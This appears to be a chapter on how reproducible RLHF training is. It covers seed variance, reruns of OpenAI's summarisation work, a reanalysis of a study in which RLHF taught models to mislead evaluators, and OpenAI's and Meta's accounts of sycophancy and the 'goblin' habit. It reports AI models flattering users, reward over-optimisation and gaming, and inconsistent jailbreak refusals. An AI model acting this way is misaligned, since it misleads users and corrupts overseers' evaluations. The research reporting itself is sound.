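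Engineers can now remove these differences, at least for small models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two training runs of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that produced identical curves. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes training a smaller Qwen model with a sampler and a trainer whose results matched bit for bit.

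Repeating a run exactly, with the same seed, is very useful for finding bugs, but it shows only one of the results the recipe can produce. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) lists a fixed seed "for replicability" among the risky uses of seeds. A result that appears with only one seed may still be due to chance, even if it can be repeated exactly.

In a long training run, rounding errors can matter about as much as a new seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, repeated the base training of a one-billion-parameter model twice, using the original seed, data order and starting weights. The two repeats ran on the same kind of hardware as each other and then received the same training as assistants. Their refusals on a large set of safety prompts agreed barely more than those of assistants whose base models had different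 seeds.

### An open rerun of the whole chain

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts. They chose this task because summaries are short, which makes training cheaper, and are easier to judge than answers to general requests. They used the public data from the OpenAI project and Pythia base models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At each size, they ran supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO with four seeds. OpenAI had searched for a good learning rate at every stage, but Huang and colleagues used a single rate throughout. They released their code, models and training records.

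The reproduction largely worked. Larger models wrote better summaries, as OpenAI had found, and GPT-3.5 rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries above the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. But the team lists more than 20 details they had to get right, some of which they inferred from OpenAI's code or its model's outputs.

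One of these details concerns how a summary ends. A training program handles several texts at once and needs them to be the same length, so it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. The loss skips the padding, since the model has nothing to learn from it. A common shortcut is to use the end-of-text token as padding. The loss then also skips the real end-of-text token after each summary, and the model never learns to stop. With a separate padding token, the team's models learned to end their summaries properly.

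The shortcut would also disrupt reinforcement learning. The reward model is trained to give its score at the end-of-text token, so its score for an unfinished summary is meaningless. Huang and colleagues therefore sampled a fixed 53 tokens, cut each summary at the first end-of-text token, and gave a score of −1 to any summary without one. A policy that had never learned to stop would score −1 on nearly everything, so the reward model's scores would have almost no influence on it. An outside team that saw the rambling summaries might well blame the preference data.

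Dropout, another routine setting, can also disrupt PPO. It switches off a random selection of the network's internal values at each training step, which helps to prevent overfitting in ordinary training. PPO divides a token's current probability by its probability at sampling, and this ratio should be exactly 1 before the first update. With dropout, the same weights might give a token a probability of 10% on one pass and 12.5% on the next. The ratio would then be 1.25, above the usual clipping limit of 1.2, so PPO would not raise the probability of a good token when it should. The KL penalty would also include differences caused only by dropout. The team turned dropout off at every stage.

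Other details affect style. OpenAI's older code had an option to divide the rewards in a batch by their standard deviation. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the summaries became shorter and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often, although they were about as good as before when compared at equal lengths. OpenAI's paper also differs from its code. For a vector of length d, the paper gives the spread of the scalar head's initial weights as 1/(d + 1), but the code uses 1/√(d + 1). With a vector of 2,048 numbers, someone following the paper would use a spread about 45 times smaller than the code's.

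Two of the runs with the smallest model failed badly. Their KL divergences from the starting policy reached about 50 and 85. At the team's β of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, but their total rewards were still higher than those of the other runs. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

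This is a clear case of over-optimisation. The smallest reward models were also the weakest, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the larger sizes. Their accuracy on held-out human comparisons varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, so the team could hardly have used it to predict which runs would fail.

A team that trained one small model with a single seed might have missed the failure or concluded that the recipe doesn't work, depending on the seed. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) complains that the published results in this field come from the small fraction of runs that worked. Huang and colleagues are unusual in also reporting the runs that failed.

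### When correcting the set-up reverses a result

A rerun can reproduce a result that still does not support the conclusion people draw from it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators but not better at the task itself. In one task, the model gets a story and a question with two possible answers, then chooses one and argues for it.

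*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, re-examined this experiment. They first ran the original code and got much the same result, in which reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But they noticed that each trained model chose one particular letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

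The code turned out to cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story. A policy trained this way can still learn to sound correct, but it has little chance of learning which answer is supported by the story.

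Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 (which can read much longer texts), and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They also ran the new model and prompt with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full text. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the new prompt was enough to remove the decline. In their summary, they attribute the original effect "entirely" to the missing text, which seems too strong given this result.

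The original team replied that they had limited the information on purpose. They argued that people who check a model's work have little time and often can't read a long source, so a reward model that doesn't see the story imitates realistic supervision. They added that popular training software also shortens long texts, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may face the same problem. Chandna and colleagues answered that judges in the earlier experiments cited as a precedent had other information to help them, and that the original paper didn't mention the missing text.

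The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Annotators sometimes judge answers about documents they haven't read, but a developer who wanted correct answers would have little reason to hide most of the story from the model answering.

The re-examination covered one of the paper's three settings and did not repeat its study with human evaluators. Each corrected run needed eight A100 GPUs for about three days, and the team could run only one at a time. An improvement of 23 points is probably too large to be luck, but a decline of 2 points could easily come from the random seed. The general worry that RLHF can reward persuasive wrong answers remains, and Chandna and colleagues say they share it.

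### How much scores change with the seed

Other seed studies give a rough idea of the size of the effect, although none tests the RLHF chain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, in the Greek project described earlier, repeated one supervised fine-tuning run with different seeds. Teke (2026), in *ufakzeka-1*, did the same with a very small Turkish chat model. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports how harmful a model's answers became after fine-tuning on ordinary data. *SD-Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning with checkable answers for search, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used it for programming.

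| Study | Training and model size | Seeds | Measure | Variation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised, 36 billion parameters | 3 | Score on Greek questions | 68.7 to 76.4 |
| Teke | Supervised, 151 million | 3 | Helpfulness, rated by a model | 75.2 to 81.2 |
| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* | Supervised, 1 billion | 5 | Harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.73 to 0.82 (most extreme case) |
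| *SD-Search* | Reinforcement learning, 3 billion | 5 | Questions answered correctly | Standard deviation of 0.8 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 7 billion | 3 | Programming problems solved | Standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | Reinforcement learning, 32 billion | 3 | Programming problems solved | Standard deviation of 0.5 points or less |

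The supervised runs in this table vary more than the reinforcement learning runs, which is surprising because sampling adds randomness to reinforcement learning. The difference is probably due more to the particular projects than to the methods. In a direct comparison in *SD-Search*, the supervised model varied slightly less than the two trained with reinforcement learning. The largest model in the table also had one of the widest ranges, so size doesn't guarantee stability.

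The Greek runs show how one weak point can move an average. Two seeds scored 76.2 and 76.4, and the third scored 68.7. The third model failed to put its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. All three models still reasoned in Greek, typically in 132 to 152 words. The demonstrations had reliably taught the language and length of the reasoning, but whether the model followed the answer format depended on the seed.

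Some of the variation in published scores comes from testing, not training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes testing nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems without retraining them. The standard deviations ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds more than 3 points. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that scores on multi-turn tasks varied by up to about 3% when only the sampling seed changed, because an early difference can change the rest of a conversation.

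If a model answers a share p of questions correctly, the standard error from having only n questions is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The sampling error is 8.4 points for a test of 30 questions with 30% correct, and 1.4 points for one of 1,000 questions with 76% correct, as in the Greek test. A longer test reduces this error but not the variation between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that training variation was about twice as large as the sampling error in their study, and larger than every difference between single runs they had been trying to explain.

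Even with many experiments, it can be hard to separate the two. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing data for software agents, using supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. Two of its results, from different stages of the project, are close to being reruns because both come from 10,000 examples based on SWE-Smith, a source of bug-fixing tasks. The two models averaged 18.8% and 16.7% on the same three benchmarks, a gap that testing noise alone could explain, given the published standard errors. In one of the project's comparisons, the three best data mixtures were only 0.7 points apart, so their order is very weak evidence of which is best.

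### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and that a new recipe truly improves the average score by Δ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many runs of each recipe:

n = 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) · σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 × 2.8², or about 16 runs of each recipe. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes 2 × 7², or about 100. Kirouane and Petrocheilos required a 90% chance of detection, which raises these numbers to about 21 and 131.

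Few teams have the compute for 200 runs, which would take about 115,000 GPU-hours if each run used as much as the corrected runs by Chandna and colleagues. Many researchers therefore train each recipe once. When σ is 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A recipe that is 5 points better on average would then score lower than the other in 24% of comparisons, and one that is 2 points better would do so in 39%.

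The required number of runs also depends on σ, the standard deviation between runs, which is hard to measure. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated σ at 4.4 points from three seeds, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Over that interval, the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point improvement ranges from 4 to about 480.

The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but the Greek runs and the failed summarisation runs look more like a process that usually works and sometimes breaks. An average describes such a process poorly, and researchers would do better to report how often the recipe fails. If it fails a quarter of the time, a team that tries three seeds has a 42% chance of seeing no failures.

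A developer who only wants a good model can train several, test them and keep the best, which *We need to talk about random seeds* classifies as a safe use of seeds. But the chosen model is not typical of its recipe. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs scores on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or nearly 6 points if the standard deviation is 5. A single rerun would therefore usually score lower than the released model, even if the team rerunning it followed the recipe perfectly.

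### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two models that each answer 80% of questions correctly might fail on the same 20%, or on two completely separate sets. If the sets are separate, one model is right and the other wrong on 40% of the questions. The story experiment gives an extreme version of this. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that always answers A and a model that always answers B both score 50% and never agree.

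Teke's three seeds are a less artificial example. Two of the resulting models scored 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, a difference no user would notice. Teke also told each model a long story and tested whether it still remembered the user's name without confusing it with a character's. In 200 trials, the first model failed 30 times and the second 59 times. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to come from testing noise.

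Chang and colleagues compared runs prompt by prompt, on a much larger scale. They started with one-billion-parameter models that another group had trained on 25 datasets, with three seeds for each. They put every model through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice, with a different seed each time, which produced 150 assistants. They then sampled 20 answers from each assistant to each of about 3,200 prompts that a safe model should refuse. The table shows how closely the refusal rates on individual prompts matched, after correction for sampling noise.

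| What differed between two assistants | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the seed for fine-tuning and DPO | 0.984 |
| The seed for base training | 0.811 |
| The seed and the data for base training | 0.779 |

Models trained with the same recipe can therefore fail safety tests on different prompts, mostly because of random differences in pretraining. Almost everyone who reruns RLHF starts every run from the same base model, so their reruns miss this variation. The reward models likewise disagreed more when their base models had different seeds.

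A correlation ignores any shift that affects all prompts equally, so the figure of 0.984 can overstate how repeatable the later stages are. If one assistant refuses every prompt 10 percentage points more often than another, their correlation is still 1. Chang and colleagues found that the seed for the later stages accounted for 19% of the variation in how often the assistants failed to refuse overall (95% interval 11% to 37%). The later seed therefore had little effect on which prompts were hard for an assistant and more effect on how cautious it was in general. That seed changed only the order of the training examples, so PPO could well produce larger differences.

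Studies of behaviour often rely on even fewer runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports rates from one fine-tuned model per setting, and repeats one setting five times with different samples of documents. It treats the single results as reasonable estimates, but acknowledges that these repeats don't cover other models, other settings or randomness in the optimiser.

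Published reruns of the full RLHF chain are rarer still. Of these studies, only the one by Huang and colleagues repeats supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO with several seeds. It measures the quality and length of summaries, so it can't show whether reruns of an assistant's recipe would be equally warm, agree with users equally often, or give the same advice on a moral question. To find out, a team would have to train perhaps 16 assistants from one recipe and ask each one the same questions many times. If answers from different assistants varied no more than repeated answers from one assistant, users couldn't tell the runs apart.

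## How small reward changes altered ChatGPT

Companies keep changing how they train their commercial assistants, and some of the changes alter an assistant's manner in ways nobody planned. OpenAI has published investigations of two such cases in ChatGPT. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, ChatGPT developed a habit of putting goblins into its metaphors.

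Both accounts come from OpenAI, which has not made public the data, reward weights or test results behind them, so nobody outside the company can check its explanations. Meta has published two reports on similar problems in its own chat products. They contain more numbers, and one describes an experiment that varied a single reward weight.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

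OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Each involved new post-training and often combined many small adjustments that developers had tested separately. The reinforcement learning stage used several reward signals, including whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it.

The April update combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations, also increased sycophancy in some cases,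 but the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The statement describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a regular part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the new element in April was probably the separate reward, not the data.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the update several times with one change left out each time, which would have tested the explanation directly. Its account of the thumbs reward is plausible, but it does not show how much of the flattery came from that reward rather than the other changes.

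### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score answers to fixed sets of prompts. It also did well in an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new model and compared their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

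The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, usage, and choices between answers shown side by side. If training rewards a model for predicted thumbs-up reactions, a higher thumbs-up rate mainly shows that the training worked, not that the answers are better, because the test and the reward miss the same flaws.

OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process.

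### How several rewards combine

When a developer uses several rewards, the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁ · r₁(x, y) + w₂ · r₂(x, y) + …

The policy learns from the differences between answers. For two answers a and b, the difference in total reward is:

w₁ · (r₁(a) − r₁(b)) + w₂ · (r₂(a) − r₂(b)) + …

A reward's influence depends on its weight and on how far apart it scores the answers. If the primary reward gives two answers the same score, even a tiny difference in an added reward determines which one scores higher overall.

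An invented example shows how two changes that look harmless can combine badly. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the policy is initially equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward is 0.6 points higher for the candid answer, while the thumbs reward is 1 point higher for the flattering answer. The KL penalty has β = 0.1, and the last column is calculated from the formula for the ideal policy.

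| Invented set-up | Weight of primary reward | Weight of thumbs reward | Candid answer's lead | How often the policy flatters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | +0.6 | 0.2% |
| Thumbs reward added | 1 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 12% |
| Primary reward halved | 0.5 | 0 | +0.3 | 5% |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 73% |

A developer who tested the two changes separately and added up their effects would expect the combination to produce about 16% flattery. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten optional changes give 1,024 possible models. The exact weights also matter to anyone rebuilding the assistant, because with both changes in place, lowering the thumbs weight from 0.4 to 0.2 would cut flattery from 73% to 27%.

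### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta ran something close to a controlled version of the GPT-4o update, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart emoji to an answer, and the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on hearts. They tested each version on real users with at least a million prompts.

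| Weight on hearts | Helpfulness as a share of all weights | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 64% | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 54% | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The second column shows how a primary reward can lose influence even when nobody lowers its weight. The helpfulness score clearly fell, though the percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Safety scores also fell.

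"Bye" became more common because users often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The policy learned to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, but the length of their answers hardly changed.

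Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The reward model learned from a tiny and probably unusual share of users' reactions, then scored every kind of conversation in its prompt set. Han and colleagues trained one model for each weight, so some of the differences could be due to the random seed. But the use of "bye" and the loss of helpfulness both grew with the weight, as one would expect if the reward caused them.

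The same experiment shows that a version can do well in an A/B test and still score low on helpfulness. Across ten earlier models, the heart reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts, so it predicted users' clicks very well. But a company that judged the three versions by hearts alone would have released the one with the lowest helpfulness score.

### Meta's twelfth character model

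Another team at Meta was more cautious about user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting several user signals, including thumbs-up reactions and whether the user continued the conversation, but judged them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

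People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, and Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Users also often ignored a useful clarifying question and rated only the final answer, so the model trained on these ratings learned to favour wordy answers over questions. The team eventually used the ratings only to help select answers for supervised fine-tuning.

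Version 12 failed in a way that resembles the GPT-4o update, except that the live test caught it. On user conversations, the reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. In the A/B test, the number of people using the characters hardly changed, and the amount of use per active user fell by 2.9%. This was over-optimisation, and the test exposed it because it measured how much people used the product instead of asking the reward model again. The team now aims to keep the reward model's preference for each new version below 65%. (More use of a chatbot is a commercial goal, of course, and may not be good for the user.)

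### Where the goblins came from

The second ChatGPT case is sillier, but OpenAI's account of it gives more figures. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users reported, including a description of ovens as "filthy little goblins".

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with them, and staff were checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The level did not seem alarming to OpenAI, and it did not investigate further until a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

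This time the staff found that most mentions of "goblin" came from one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The system prompt for this personality, "Nerdy", asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

A playful prompt alone would produce some of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI took answers generated during reinforcement learning and compared those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had unintentionally given higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited.

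Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that goblins and high scores appear together only because some tasks tend to produce both. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the word from the effect of the style. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answer and scoring it again would show how much the word itself affected the score.

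Mother Jones describes the reward scores as coming from human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model produced them. An AI judge instructed to reward nerdy playfulness could also have given high scores to mentions of goblins, so the case may be an example of AI feedback and not of RLHF in the original sense.

### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but it found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

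A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the log-odds of a goblin appearing under system prompt s are the sum of two parts:

log-odds(goblin | s) = b + cₛ

Here b is a general tendency that applies under every prompt, and cₛ is specific to one prompt. All prompts share the same network, so training under the Nerdy prompt can change either term. If it raises only cₛ for the Nerdy prompt, behaviour under other prompts stays the same. If it raises b by ln 3, the odds triple under every prompt. A rate of 1% under the Nerdy prompt would become about 3%, and a rate of 0.01% elsewhere about 0.03%. OpenAI's finding looks like a change mostly in b. The Nerdy prompt could still account for most mentions of goblins, because it started from a much higher rate.

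In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what determines how far such a habit spreads. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach small Qwen and Llama models to mention goblins, training each under one of 15 system prompts, and measured how much more often each model mentioned goblins under its training prompt than under the others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the gap was only 17 percentage points for Qwen and 10 for Llama, so the habit spread widely. With a prompt called Playful Mentor, which sounds much like the Nerdy one, the gap was 62 points.

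They explain the difference by supposing that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and other personas specific to particular prompts. To test this, they compared the network's average internal activity under each prompt with its activity under the default prompt. The more similar the two were before training, the more widely the new behaviour tended to spread to other prompts. Across four behaviours, the correlation between how far the training prompt was from the default and how much the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

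The order of training also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model on goblins without a system prompt and then trained it to be sycophantic under another prompt, the sycophancy spread further to other prompts. The gap between the training prompt and the others fell from 20.7 points to 7.4. Although unrelated to sycophancy, the first stage had apparently brought the later prompts closer to the default. If the same holds for a commercial assistant, two developers could make the same two changes in opposite orders and get different models.

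These experiments taught the habit directly from examples, whereas ChatGPT picked it up through reinforcement learning, so they can't show exactly what happened at OpenAI. They do suggest a remedy. During goblin training under the helpful-assistant prompt, the team added a KL penalty for any change in the model's behaviour under the default prompt:

loss = (loss on goblin examples) + KL(π₀( · | default prompt) ‖ π( · | default prompt))

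The Qwen model still mentioned goblins in 61% of its answers under the training prompt. Its average rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%, although the penalty applied only to the default prompt.

### How later models inherited the habit

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after the launch of GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions fell. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

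OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop. The reward encouraged a playful style, and some of the highly rated answers contained creature words. The policy then used those words more often in the answers it generated during training. Developers reused some of these answers as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more likely. A search of GPT-5.5's demonstrations found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The same habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

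The strength of such a loop depends on how much of the training text earlier models wrote. Let pₖ be the share of answers with a goblin in generation k of the model. Suppose that generation k writes a share m of the next model's demonstrations, that the other demonstrations mention goblins at a rate h, and that reinforcement learning multiplies the rate by g. Then:

pₖ₊₁ = g · (m · pₖ + (1 − m) · h)

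In another invented example, m is a half. If g is 1.5, the rate settles at three times h. If g is 2.5, the rate grows with each new model until goblins are too common for the formula to apply. If the developer removes the reward, so that g is 1, the excess over h only halves with each new model, so a developer who wants the habit gone quickly also has to clean the demonstrations.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It may have learned from the Nerdy reward as well as from the old answers, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed. For Codex, its coding tool, the company added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which starts "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons" and makes an exception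 for creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's question. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the same prompt.

Earlier models can also influence later ones through the prompts used in reinforcement learning. At Meta, these prompts were real conversations, so they contained answers written by previous versions. Nie and colleagues tried to stop their model from using more and more emojis by deleting them from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying the style of the earlier turns. That probably explains part of the increase, but the reward model could still reward a cheerful tone, and emojis may have increased along with it.

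The Meta team also trained two copies of one model, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with older versions. The first copy got 10.6% more use per active user. The reward models also went out of date. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of annotators' choices in that month's batch, but between 56% and 58% in the next three batches. A team that repeated Meta's procedure a year later with new conversations and comparisons would be training on different data, even if it copied every setting.

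With a chain of models like this, the result of a rerun depends on which model it starts from. If OpenAI retrained GPT-5.5 on the stored demonstrations with a new random seed, the model would very probably mention goblins again, because the demonstrations do. If OpenAI repeated the series from GPT-5.1 onwards, each model would write new demonstrations for the next. The Nerdy reward would probably still favour whimsical language, but if the early samples happened to contain more dragons than goblins, later models might mention dragons instead.

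## What outsiders can and cannot rebuild

OpenAI could attempt such a rerun because it has the demonstrations, the reward and the earlier models. An outside team would have only what the company has published, which is very little for current commercial assistants. Some other developers publish far more, and their projects show how close a rebuild can get.

### Who publishes what

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sell access to those assistants but withhold the weights. Developers of open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen 3 let anyone download the finished model but withhold most of what went into it. A few groups release nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most complete examples, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI.

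| Ingredient | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Qwen 3 32B | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Base weights | No | No | Yes, with the training text |
| Demonstrations and prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Comparisons | Only some early sets, such as Anthropic's from 2022 | No | Yes, but without human judges |
| Annotator guidelines | OpenAI's for InstructGPT | No | Instructions for the AI judge |
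| Reward models | No | No | A public Qwen model acts as judge |
| Code and settings | No | In outline | Yes, with training logs |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No | Yes |

Even the last column lacks human feedback. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it. The nearest substitutes are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, the largest recent collections of human preferences released for training models. The latest, HelpSteer3-Preference, covers a range of tasks and languages.

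Outsiders can train a reward model on a public dataset of human comparisons, but the annotators compared other models' answers, so the reward model may judge a new policy's answers less reliably. Even if OpenAI released every comparison behind ChatGPT, an outside team would get the full benefit of that data only if its own policy wrote much like OpenAI's.

Using a different base model can change the result a great deal. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compares several base models trained on the same demonstrations. On the MATH problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5%, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4%, and a version of that Qwen model with extra mathematical training scored 56.4%.

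Public prompts also differ from those a company collects from its own users. The Olmo team drew on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found a lot of role-play in it. In an intermediate set of 57,819 prompts, a character called Natsuki appeared 1,284 times. The team limited each such character to ten examples. A company's own user prompts would have their own oddities to correct, and outsiders can't know what those are.

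### Settings that a list of settings leaves out

Two teams can use the same data, learning rate and batch size and still train different models. Lambert and colleagues noticed that their training code produced worse models than other set-ups, and traced most of the gap to how a popular software library averaged the loss.

Suppose a batch contains two answers with n₁ and n₂ tokens, and their total losses are l₁ and l₂. If the processor handles both at once, the library computes:

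loss = (l₁ + l₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

If the processor has too little memory for both, the program handles them one at a time and averages the results:

loss = ½ · (l₁/n₁ + l₂/n₂)

Suppose a batch contains two answers, of 10 and 90 tokens. If the loss is averaged over all the tokens at once, each token has a weight of 1/100. If it is averaged within each answer and then across the two, each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short answer and 1/180 in the long one, so the short answer's tokens count nine times as much. Two teams whose hardware splits the batch differently could therefore teach the model different things from the same demonstrations, even though both would report the same batch size. The Tülu team avoided the problem by summing the losses instead of averaging them.

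The chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, also matters a little. The average score of an early Tülu 3 model ranged from 51.6 to 53.0 across five templates. One difference between the templates was a line break before the model's answer.

Some training choices are never expressed as settings. To choose among checkpoints, the Olmo team asked each one questions and judged the answers partly by feel, which they call a "vibe test". The checkpoint they chose after supervised fine-tuning was a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. Lambert thinks no book could give an exact RLHF recipe for a particular need, and notes that training a modern language model often involves a technical team of tens to hundreds of people.

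### What the open projects achieved

In 2023, open research groups were still working out how to run PPO reliably on language models. That year, a team led from Fudan University published *Secrets of RLHF*, along with reward models and code. The team concluded that limiting how far the policy can move is the key to making PPO work. A reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work followed in 2024.

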